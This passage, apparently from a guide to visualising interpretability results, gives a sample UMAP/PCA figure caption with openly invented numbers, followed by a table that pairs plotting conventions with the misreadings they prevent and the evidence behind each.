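| down | 0.64 (0.06) | 0.08 (0.16) | 0.20 (0.30) | 0.08 (0.08) | 0.25 |

"The" still gets most of the attention, but it contributes the least in every row where the head can attend to more than one token. In the last row, the cell for "Cat" used to be white, but "Cat" contributes more than twice as much as "The".

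For the embedding plot, suppose that an author has activation vectors for 5,000 news articles on five topics, and that UMAP shows five separate groups. The figure should have a UMAP panel without tick marks and a PCA panel with the explained variance on each axis. Both panels should have equal scales and small, partly transparent points in random order. A caption with invented results might read:

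> Left: UMAP layout of 5,000 activation vectors from layer 12, one per news article, coloured by topic. All vectors have norm 1. The layout uses Euclidean distance and 15 neighbours, and is initialised with Laplacian eigenmaps. On average, 3 of a vector's 10 nearest neighbours in the full space are also among its 10 nearest on the plot (random positions would give 0.02). Gap widths and group sizes do not reliably show how different the vectors are. Right: the same vectors on the first two PCA axes, which explain 15% of the variance. Points that overlap here may be far apart in the full space. The silhouette score of the topics in the full space is 0.08. UMAP layouts with 5 and 50 neighbours showed the same five groups.

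The silhouette score helps readers most here because it shows that the topics are barely separated in the full space, however wide the gaps look on the left.

| Convention | Misreading addressed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No tick marks on t-SNE or UMAP plots | Measuring distances that the method doesn't preserve | Expert advice; effect on readers untested |
| Explained variance on PCA axes | Taking plotted distance for full distance | Mathematics |
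| Equal scales on both axes | Seeing equal gaps as unequal | Mathematics |
| A sentence on what distance doesn't show | Comparing gaps between clusters | Expert advice; effect on readers untested |
| Share of preserved neighbours, with a chance baseline | Assuming that all neighbours on the plot are real | Mathematics; hard to say what counts as good |
| Silhouette score of the original vectors | Taking wide gaps for strong separation | Mathematics, and the impostor data of Bergam and colleagues |
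| Several methods that work differently | Taking one method's artefact for a pattern in the data | Expert advice, with examples from real data |
| Lines between truly close points | Seeing one continuous group as two | Tests on data by Saidi and colleagues; indirect evidence from readers |
| Fixed colour scale shared by all panels | Taking equal shades for equal weights when the scales differ | Mathematics |
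| Marked equal share | Taking a weight as large or small without regard to text length | Mathematics |
| Separate mark for exact zero | Confusing unavailable tokens with ignored ones | Mathematics |
| Bars instead of coloured words | Overrating longer words | Reader experiment by Schuff and colleagues |
| Printed numbers | Misjudging a shade | Reader experiments show large errors for shades; numbers remove the need to judge them |
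| Weight multiplied by norm | Taking attention for contribution | Mathematics, and a translation test by Kobayashi and colleagues |
| Histogram and examples from several levels | Taking a feature's peak for its usual behaviour | Studies of features; effect on readers untested |
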